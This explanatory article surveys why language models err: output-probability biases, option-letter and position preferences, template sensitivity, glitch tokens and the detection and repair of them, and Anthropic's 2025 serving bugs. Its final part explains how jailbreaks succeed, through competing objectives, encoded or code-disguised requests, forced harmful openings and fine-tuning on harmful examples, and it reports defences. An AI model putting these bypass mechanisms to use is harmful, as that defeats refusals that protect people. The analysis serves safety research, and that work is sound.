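Pre-training rewards a model for assigning high probability to text that people actually write. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this leaves traces even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximizes

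P(input | output) · P(output).

The second factor is how common the output text is. In a task such as decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate and the second should make no difference. But a model learns the first factor only approximately, so several candidates remain possible and the more common text has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the task models learn has this structure, not that models compute the two factors separately.

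"Embers of Autoregression" tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, varying how common the task, the input or the correct output was. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is about 60 times more common on the internet than a shift of 2, because people use it to hide spoilers. The two are equally hard to decode, but both models did much better with a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 2, "Well, if they don't come, so be it", as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

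To vary how likely the correct output was, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make a third, even less likely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for likely outputs to 53% for unlikely ones. Unlikely inputs had a smaller effect. In the encoding task, where the sentence is the input, GPT-4 encoded 21% of likely sentences correctly and 11% of unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

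These experiments varied the prompts but not the training data, so they show that the models did worse on rare material, but the role of training frequency is inferred. They also support an explanation of formatting effects only indirectly. A superficial change makes only the input less familiar, not the task or the correct answer, and unfamiliar input had the weakest effect. However, formatting can also make the expected form of the answer less familiar. Tokenizers normally attach a space to the word after it, so a separate space token followed by "D" is rare in a model's input. That could explain why the joined form did better in the experiment with "Answer:", although the experiment did not test this explanation.

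Reasoning training reduced the problem but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tests. However, on all four tasks used for the comparison, o1 was still more accurate when the correct output was likely text than when it was unlikely. The size of this effect may be quite different in newer reasoning models.

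### Preferred letters, positions and examples

Models also favour particular option letters regardless of the question. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models, all now outdated, and moved the correct option to the same letter in every MMLU question. GPT-3.5 scored 74.2% when the correct answer was always C and 60.9% when it was always D. Llama 30B's score ranged from 68.2% with A to 41.2% with D.

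Zheng and colleagues tested two possible reasons why a model might favour some options in multiple-choice questions: it might prefer a letter such as A as a token, or it might prefer whatever comes first. They shuffled the letters so that, for example, B could label the third option. They also removed the letters and had the model choose between the texts of the options. They measured bias as the standard deviation in accuracy across the letters or positions of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of the bias, while position effects were irregular but still pronounced in some models. Removing the letters also changes how the model answers and how the evaluator scores it, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the letters.

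They describe the effect of the letters with a product:

P(letter) = prior(letter) × belief(option) / Z,

where the prior is the model's preference for the letter, the belief is its preference for the option's content, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a belief of 0.55 in the right option and 0.45 in the wrong one, and priors of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the right option is under A, it wins by 0.33 to 0.18. Under B it loses by 0.22 to 0.27. With a belief of 0.8 in the right option, the model would choose it under either letter.

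Later experiments complicate the conclusion about letters. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, considered the test with shuffled letters inconclusive because its results varied widely between models. When they replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, models still favoured some symbols, and shuffling these changed the bias unpredictably. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports the opposite ranking of the two causes. When three models saw the answer options for 400 legal questions without the questions themselves, their bias depended mainly on position and secondarily on the labels. The models had little else to base a choice on, so their preferences may differ in normal use.

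Ok and colleagues help to explain what these preferences do. They show that, when every option appears equally often in every position,

unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew.

The unevenness is the standard deviation of each letter's share of the answers. The skew is the same measure, taken only over questions where the model changes its answer as the options rotate. On the other questions, the model sticks to one option and so chooses each letter once, which favors no letter. The unevenness therefore equals the fraction of questions that flip times the skew. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.1 and one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.4 both have an unevenness of 0.04, though the first changes its answer on four times as many questions.

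They then estimated each model's letter preferences from 5% of the questions and divided its output probabilities on the rest by those estimates. This lowered the skew, whereas dividing by the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters raised it. But the correction hardly reduced the number of flips. Letter preferences therefore seem to explain which letter a model picks when its answer is unstable better than they explain why the answer is unstable. Combining each order of the options with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, partly because some questions then got the same wrong answer each time.

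Position preferences are small in some stronger models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five randomly ordered options in 22.1% of 29,580 answers about escalation, compared with the 20% expected if it had no preference. The law school study found that shuffling the options changed accuracy by less than two points for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a preference can be hard to detect when accuracy is high. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only where base accuracy was roughly 60–95%.

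Solved examples in a prompt also bias a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, varied the examples they gave GPT-3 and found that it favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, close to its end, or common in pre-training text. In one test of classifying text as positive or negative, most of the examples were positive but the last was negative, and nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. Varying the examples directly provides causal evidence, but only for a single family of models that is now several generations old.

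### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

A model might also learn that certain sentence structures go with certain subjects, and rely on the structure instead of the meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model could answer "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar sequence of parts of speech.

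To find out whether training can create this dependence, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own grammatical template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, so a sentence about a country might say that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" it. The researchers then tested the models with the trained sentences, with sentences borrowed from another subject, and with versions that kept the grammar but replaced key words with their opposites. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models.

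| Model | Trained sentence | Sentence from another subject | Opposite meaning, same grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Larger models depended at least as much on the familiar structure. The 13B model was more accurate than the 1B model on paraphrases within a subject (0.84 versus 0.53), but its accuracy fell to 0.50 on paraphrases from another subject.

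Of the experiments on these causes, this is the only one that intervened on training, which makes it strong evidence that a model can learn such a link. It is weaker evidence that the link explains ordinary errors. In the fine-tuning data, each kind of fact had exactly one template, an association far stricter than in normal text. And because the wording was neutral, the template was often the only clue to which fact the model should supply. A person is associated with a birthplace, an occupation and a religion, so a model that used the template to choose between them was not simply making a mistake. The accuracy on sentences with the opposite meaning is more troubling, because there the models completed the usual fact although the sentence now denied it. (Structure can carry real information, and a later section discusses what goes wrong when training teaches a model to ignore it.)

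Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned, using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. When judging the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 with templates classed as familiar and reworded with synonyms, and 0.48 with other templates reworded the same way. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But the researchers classed a template as familiar for a given example if the model had answered that example correctly with it, so a model whose answers depended on the template for reasons other than familiarity could show the same gap. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had been trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

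### A weaker internal signal for truth

The explanations so far mostly concern why a model favours one answer. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ask whether unfamiliar wording also weakens the model's knowledge of the fact. For each of ten open-weight models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations at the end of a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the activations contain information about truth.

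They then changed the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, translation and negation. They trained new probes on the changed statements, so a failure would not merely mean that an old probe did not transfer. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Most training data is secret, but for OLMo Haller and colleagues could check the measure against the published data, and perplexity closely tracked how often the statements' word sequences occurred there.

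On simple factual statements in their original form, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly, ranking the true statement above the false one in at least 96% of random pairs. The separation became worse as the statements' perplexity rose, and the same happened on three other sets of questions and in most of the models. It declined fastest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and hardly at all in Gemma 3 4B. Even among questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form, the separation declined at least as fast as among all questions.

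Haller and colleagues changed the wording themselves, so they could show that the edits weakened the signal. The proposed explanation, that the edits made the wording unfamiliar, rests on a correlation with perplexity that has exceptions. Translation into French and Spanish barely raised the perplexity but weakened the signal more than the other edits did. Negation changed neither the perplexity nor the signal. Subjects whose questions already had a higher perplexity were not consistently more fragile, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more training text on a subject makes knowledge of it robust.

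Whether the weaker signal causes wrong answers is also untested. A probe shows what information a classifier can extract from the activations, but the model may not use that information when it answers. A direct test would restore the original signal in the activations for an edited prompt and check whether the correct answer returned. Haller and colleagues claim only that brittle representations of knowledge probably play a key role, and they do not rule out other causes. Their account fits a finding they cite from Gonen and colleagues, that prompts with higher perplexity led to worse performance.

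### Why no format is best for every question

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measured how far some templates are simply clearer than others. If they were, an evaluator could find the best one and use it everywhere. Sadrieh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B in several ways and tested them on 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 human-written templates.

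For each dataset, he calculated two spans. The global span is the difference between the average scores of the best and worst templates. The local span takes the difference between the best and worst template for each question separately, and then averages these differences. The interaction fraction is

1 − global span / local span.

Suppose a model gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong with template X, and does the reverse with template Y. It scores 50% with both templates, so the global span is 0. The local span is 1 because switching templates changes the result on each question. The interaction fraction is also 1. If the model instead gets both questions right with X and both wrong with Y, both spans are 1 and the interaction fraction is 0.

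The fraction averaged 54% over all models and datasets, so more than half of the difference between the best and worst result on a typical question was not due to one template being better overall. It exceeded 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The average was lower for Qwen3 8B (41%) than for Qwen3 0.6B (66%), but the two Llama models differed little.

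The figure is a share of the distance between extremes, not of the variance, so it is not comparable with a brittleness score. The local span is also calculated from the best and worst template for each question, which tends to raise the fraction when there are many templates. The main scoring method measured how much of the reference answer's wording appeared in the model's output, so some of the variation may reflect the model's phrasing rather than its correctness.

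Even so, the mechanisms above would produce this kind of interaction. A template that slightly favours option A helps on close questions where A is correct, hurts on close questions where A is wrong, and has no effect on the rest. Which option is favoured also depends on the model. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested models that graded text by choosing from a list of scores. Under the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first entries in the list, while Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B favoured the last ones.

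Some choices help or hurt almost everywhere. Joining the space to the answer letter raised the MMLU score of every model in that experiment. In Sadrieh's data, a few templates did badly on nearly all HellaSwag questions. The interaction fraction there was only 15%, so discarding those templates would remove most of the variation. On ANLI, however, the template with the highest average would still be the wrong one for many individual questions.

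## Glitch tokens and faults in the serving software

The formatting effects described so far mostly change answers that were already close calls. A glitch token can make a model fail at even a task as simple as repeating a word, and a bug in the software that runs the model can corrupt the answer to an ordinary prompt.

### How a vocabulary entry stays untrained

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. Every join adds an entry to the vocabulary, so a string that is frequent in the sample, such as a username, can become a single token. Developers then train the model separately, usually on a larger, differently filtered collection of text. If the filter removes the pages with the username, the token stays in the vocabulary but rarely appears in the training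 data.

BPE also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for " TheNitromeFan", a username, and another for " TheNitrome", an intermediate token used to build it. The tokenizer uses the shorter entry only when something other than "Fan" follows. Some entries come from a single document. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several odd tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file of Wordle solutions that included Swiss German words.

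A model stores an input embedding for each token, a list of numbers it looks up when the token appears in a prompt. Training adjusts this list only when the token appears in the training text. If the token never appears there, the list keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which makes parameters slightly smaller at every step.

The model also has an output embedding w for each token, which it uses to compute the token's probability. In plain gradient descent, each prediction changes w by

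−η (p − y) h,

where η is the step size, p is the probability the model gave the token, h is the list of activations behind the prediction, and y is 1 if the token was the correct one and 0 if not. For a token that never appears, y is always 0, so every step pushes w away from h. Training therefore teaches the model never to write the token, while its input embedding remains close to meaningless. A request to repeat the token runs into both problems.

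### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Cooper and Watkins describe finding such tokens by accident. They were sorting GPT embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. They expected typical words but found strange strings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. Many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary.

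When users asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute", according to a February 2023 thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, reports a more systematic test. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens but all of 100 English words and all of 100 random strings of letters and digits. Unfamiliar text alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. The tokenizer splits random strings into familiar pieces but keeps " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token.

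The usernames suggest how the mismatch arose. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior*, Willison (2023) notes that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The token probably comes from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. Such posts would make a username very common in a sample of Reddit text, but a developer would have good reason to leave the posts out when training the model.

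### Finding glitch tokens from the embeddings

Land and Bartolo turned these observations into an automatic search. They first convert each vocabulary entry to text and tokenize that text again. If the result is a different token, normal text can't produce the original entry, so they exclude it. They also exclude entries that contain only part of a character.

They then rank the remaining tokens by how untrained they look. Where a model has separate input and output embeddings, they look for input embeddings close to zero. Some models use the same numbers for both, and there the output side gives a better signal, because training pushes all unseen tokens in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens they know to be unused, which gives a reference vector u. For every other token, they compute

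C = 1 − (w · u) / (‖w‖ ‖u‖).

C is 0 when w points in exactly the same direction as u, so a low value is suspicious.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce a normal token. They confirm a candidate if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, and found that the rankings closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. Testing almost the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%.

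| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built on the model's own training data | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer, and OLMo reused GPT-NeoX's. GPT-J and OLMo were trained on different data from the earlier models and have many more glitch tokens. The mismatch explanation predicts this pattern, but the comparisons are not controlled, because the models also differ in size and training settings. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. For Qwen1.5, Land and Bartolo confirmed 83% of the candidates, so a search beyond the top 2% would probably have found more.

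Outsiders cannot inspect the embeddings of commercial models, but they can ask a model to repeat suspicious strings. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens from their lists of candidate glitch tokens. Some candidates caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a different tokenizer. A new vocabulary can remove old glitch tokens and introduce others. GPT-4o's vocabulary included phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* links to tests in which the DeepSeek models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

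The evidence for the newest commercial models is weaker. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, write that the problem persists in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, citing forum posts. The GPT-6 post is a bug report about endless repetition, which could have other causes.

### Searching activations, and searching with gradients

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that glitch tokens produced unusual activations in Llama 2, differing most from normal tokens in the later layers. Their method, *GlitchProber*, uses this difference to find glitch tokens. It asks the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of its vocabulary and records the activations in selected layers. It then compresses each record to 75 numbers and trains a classifier to distinguish the tokens the model failed to repeat from those it repeated correctly. Finally, it runs the classifier on the rest of the vocabulary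 and asks the model to repeat every flagged token.

On five open models from 2023 and 2024, this method took 89 minutes on average, compared with about 27 hours for testing every token. It found 64% of the glitch tokens, with no false alarms. The lack of false alarms is unsurprising, because glitch tokens were defined as those that fail the repetition test, and the method's last step applies that same test.

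GlitchMiner, which Wu and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, uses gradients instead. In a gradient-based search, a program calculates which small change to an embedding would most increase a measure of failure, then tries real tokens in that direction and repeats from there. The search doesn't have to test every token, but it needs access to the model's parameters. Tang and colleagues list GlitchMiner among the methods that identify glitch tokens by the model's failure to repeat them.

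The totals from these studies are not comparable. For Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 in the chat version of the same model, a fifth of its vocabulary. They tested every token and counted it as a glitch after a single failure to return its exact string, so a model could fail by leaving out a space at the start. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, added two tests, spelling the token and counting its characters, and found 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models. Their prompts included solved examples, which probably prevented some failures.

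Land and Bartolo's count best fits the usual meaning of "glitch token", because the broader tests also flag tokens that the model uses correctly but cannot spell.

### Repair by training or by changing activations

Training a model on the tokens it missed is one remedy, but it can damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of repeating a token. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, about the level of random guessing, and its score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. A gentler procedure that mixed in ordinary text might have done less damage.

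They also tried correcting the activations while the model runs. They identified neurons that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens, and others that are never active for normal tokens. When a glitch token appears, GlitchProber raises the activations of the first group and lowers those of the second. This repaired an average of 50% of the glitch tokens across the five models. It did much less harm than fine-tuning, although Llama 2's MMLU score still fell to 41.7%.

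### Repair by cutting the text differently

GlitchPatch, from October 2026, leaves the model unchanged and gives it different tokens for the same text. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a glitch token in one model. When asked about "fort awesome", the model described an icon library, but without the space it described a game about building forts.

The simplest fix would be to delete the BPE rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B. It repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but also broke 10% and 6% of the normal tokens, so total failures rose. For example, the glitch token "rastructure" is also a step in building "Infrastructure". Without the rule, the tokenizer cut "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model no longer passed the tests on it.

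GlitchPatch therefore keeps the tokenizer and adds a table of replacements. For each glitch token, a program lists the ways of composing the same string from normal tokens, ranks them with a cheap estimate, and tests the best eight in full prompts. A candidate must pass one check each for repetition, spelling and length. The program then scores it on twelve further prompts:

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02A/8.

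F is the number of prompts that failed with the original token and now succeed. P is the number that originally succeeded, R is the number of those that now fail, and A is the number of extra tokens.

Suppose the original token succeeds on five prompts and fails on seven. A replacement that fixes six of the failures, breaks one success and adds two tokens scores 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.005 = 0.095. If it broke nothing, it would score 0.495. The program takes the highest-scoring candidate above 0.05 and adds it to the table if it passes four more tests. When the glitch token later appears in a prompt, the software substitutes the replacement from the table.

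Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on ten open models and counted a token as a glitch if it failed a repetition, spelling or length test. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Tokens that fail repetition | Tokens that fail any of the three tests | Share of the latter repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 15,878 | 91.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 36,045 | 89.0 |
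| Qwen3.8 27B | 16,884 | 29,451 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 22,026 | 85.0 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 12,204 | 20,444 | 83.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 3,058 | 6,240 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 48,287 | 80.5 |

The average repair rate over all ten models was 85%, or 82% counting only tokens that failed the repetition test. The best method that changes the model itself, a small trained add-on called GlitchCleaner, repaired 71%. GlitchProber repaired 25% here, half the rate in its own paper, which used older models and only the repetition test.

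No normal token got worse. The design guarantees this for normal tokens tested on their own, because the table contains only glitch tokens. Repaired tokens could still affect how well the model handles the surrounding text, so Tang and colleagues put them into sentences and asked the model about nearby words. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The benefit was smaller on practical tasks. Five of the models were tested on questions about a named thing, exact copying of a sentence, and code that used the token as a name. Their average accuracy rose from 45% to 68%.

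The GlitchPatch evaluation also tested three models on harmful requests containing glitch tokens. The share of unsafe outputs fell from 23.4% to 6.1% with GlitchPatch. The paper doesn't report the rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 6.1% is related to tokenization.

This method has no usable replacement for 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens, mostly because those tokens are already very short. It also needs a list of glitch tokens in advance, and it changes only the input, so it doesn't help if the model has to write a glitch token itself. A developer who fine-tunes the model or changes its vocabulary has to rebuild the replacement table. Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors.

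For most users, the patch would make little difference. Only 1.5% of questions in four standard benchmarks contained a token from the replacement tables. On those 489 questions, the patch corrected five answers and made two correct answers wrong. It would matter more in a program that has to handle the same rare username or product name every day.

### Why other unusual tokenizations often do no harm

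GlitchPatch works only if models can read text split differently from how the tokenizer would normally split it. *Broken Tokens?*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, found that they often can. This is compatible with the existence of glitch tokens because the two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. A non-standard tokenization usually consists of familiar pieces in an unusual arrangement, which other layers can combine much as they combine the pieces of a misspelled word. A glitch token is produced by the tokenizer's normal rules, but training barely changed its embedding, so the later layers have little information to use.

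The experiment with deleted rules shows that this tolerance has limits. Only some normal tokens lost their usual form in that experiment, so the failure rate among those must have been higher than the overall 6–10%. Splitting glitch tokens into single characters or bytes repaired only 48–54% of them on the three models tested, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch did better because it chose the pieces separately for each token.

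Spelling and counting letters are also severe tests. A model could fail to count the letters in "Infrastructure" when the word is split into different tokens, yet still understand a question about roads. But the choice of tokens can matter in normal use, as the experiments with a space before the answer letter showed.

### When the fault lies outside the model

Serving software sends each user's request to a computer, runs the model there and picks tokens from the model's probabilities. In August 2025, Claude users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributes the decline to three separate bugs, none of which was a flaw in what the models had learned.

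One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's summary. Another bug, a configuration error, corrupted outputs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that users saw odd characters or broken code.

The third bug affected the choice of tokens. Serving software often picks each token from the k most probable, which a fast approximate routine can find without sorting the whole vocabulary. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* explains that a compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions, mistranslated this routine for Google's TPU chips. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 3.

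Users didn't all see the same symptoms, because the bugs overlapped and Anthropic ran Claude on three hardware platforms. The first complaints looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Willison quotes Anthropic's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

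Engineers reversed the configuration error on 2 September. They corrected the routing and withdrew the faulty token routine for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, then withdrew the routine for Opus 3 on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded that the company had identified the root causes and saw no continuing problems. Restoring an earlier version also tests the diagnosis, because the symptoms should disappear if the change caused them.

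Bugs like these can also mislead a robustness study. If an evaluator had run the original prompts in July and the edited ones at the end of August, the edits would have seemed to lower Claude's accuracy even if they had no effect. Running both versions in random order over the same period would have exposed them to the bugs about equally.

Training on prompts would not have fixed the three bugs. Suppose a model gives the token "4" a probability of 0.95 after "2 + 2 =", but a faulty routine drops that token from the list of candidates, so the software has to pick another token. Further training might raise the probability to 0.99, but the routine would still drop "4".

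## Why jailbreaks work, and defences that train or guard against attackers

Glitch tokens and serving bugs are faults, but most jailbreaks exploit abilities that developers wanted a model to have, such as following detailed instructions, playing a role or reading code. Refusal training is meant to stop the model using these abilities for harmful requests. Researchers have three main explanations for why this training often fails when someone disguises the request, and each points to a different kind of defence.

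### Helpfulness competes with refusal

A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that attackers make these goals conflict. An attacker writes a request so that refusing it would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. Training penalized both, so the model may comply instead, a failure the paper calls competing objectives.

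They tested the idea on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. An attack that restricted how the model could word its reply raised GPT-4's rate to 25%. Reversing the restrictions lowered the rate to zero, although the prompt looked just as unusual. The effect came from what the instructions asked for, not merely from their odd format.

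Safety training also covers a narrower range of text than pre-training, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. When they wrote the requests in a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of them and forbidden answers to 3%. GPT-4, which could read the encoding, gave forbidden answers to 34%. The more capable model was less safe here, probably because its safety training did not cover requests written in the encoding.

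*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Requests disguised as programming tasks got harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B in 35% of cases and from the 70B version in 69%.

Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will solve neither problem. More data doesn't guarantee that refusals will generalize as widely as abilities do, and the conflict between goals is part of the training objective itself. Reinforcement learning for chatbots often maximizes something like

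average reward − β · KL(model, pre-trained model),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the pre-trained model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty helps to preserve general abilities, but it also pulls the model back towards one that had no refusal training.

The two ideas have some predictive value, because Wei and colleagues used them to design new attacks. Their best attack worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, compared with 75% for the best attack they took from a public website. But they had no access to the models' parameters or training data, so their evidence about causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes their account as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as poorly understood.

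### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a more specific explanation. A model writes its reply one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token of the reply. Training can make the product very small by lowering only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful reply, but if it does start one, it continues about as readily as it did before the training.

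Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Such an opening made even a model without refusal training look safe. The pre-trained Llama 2 7B complied with 69% of harmful requests, but with only 2% when Qi and colleagues made it start with the most effective refusal phrase. When they made the chat model start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% with the first 40 tokens.

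Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example answers don't begin to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only replies that the model generates. Once nearly all of its replies to harmful requests start with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalize.

To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples that each contained a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful reply and then a refusal. The beginning was empty half the time and otherwise had a random length of up to 100 tokens. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would keep its other behaviour.

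After this training, the success rate with 40 forced tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of attacks that search for an effective string of extra tokens fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. General helpfulness fell slightly, with a judge preferring the model's answers to those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Shallow refusals therefore explain many of these failures, but almost a fifth of the searches still succeeded.

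Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

Newer training methods can affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a staged version of it. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as DPO did. Models trained with it also resisted forced openings better, as the explanation from Qi and colleagues predicts.

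### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model might comply with a jailbreak because it doesn't detect the harm in the disguised request, or it might detect the harm and comply anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Chat software places a few formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the last formatting token mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. When they removed the formatting tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%.

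They then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request:

v = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests.

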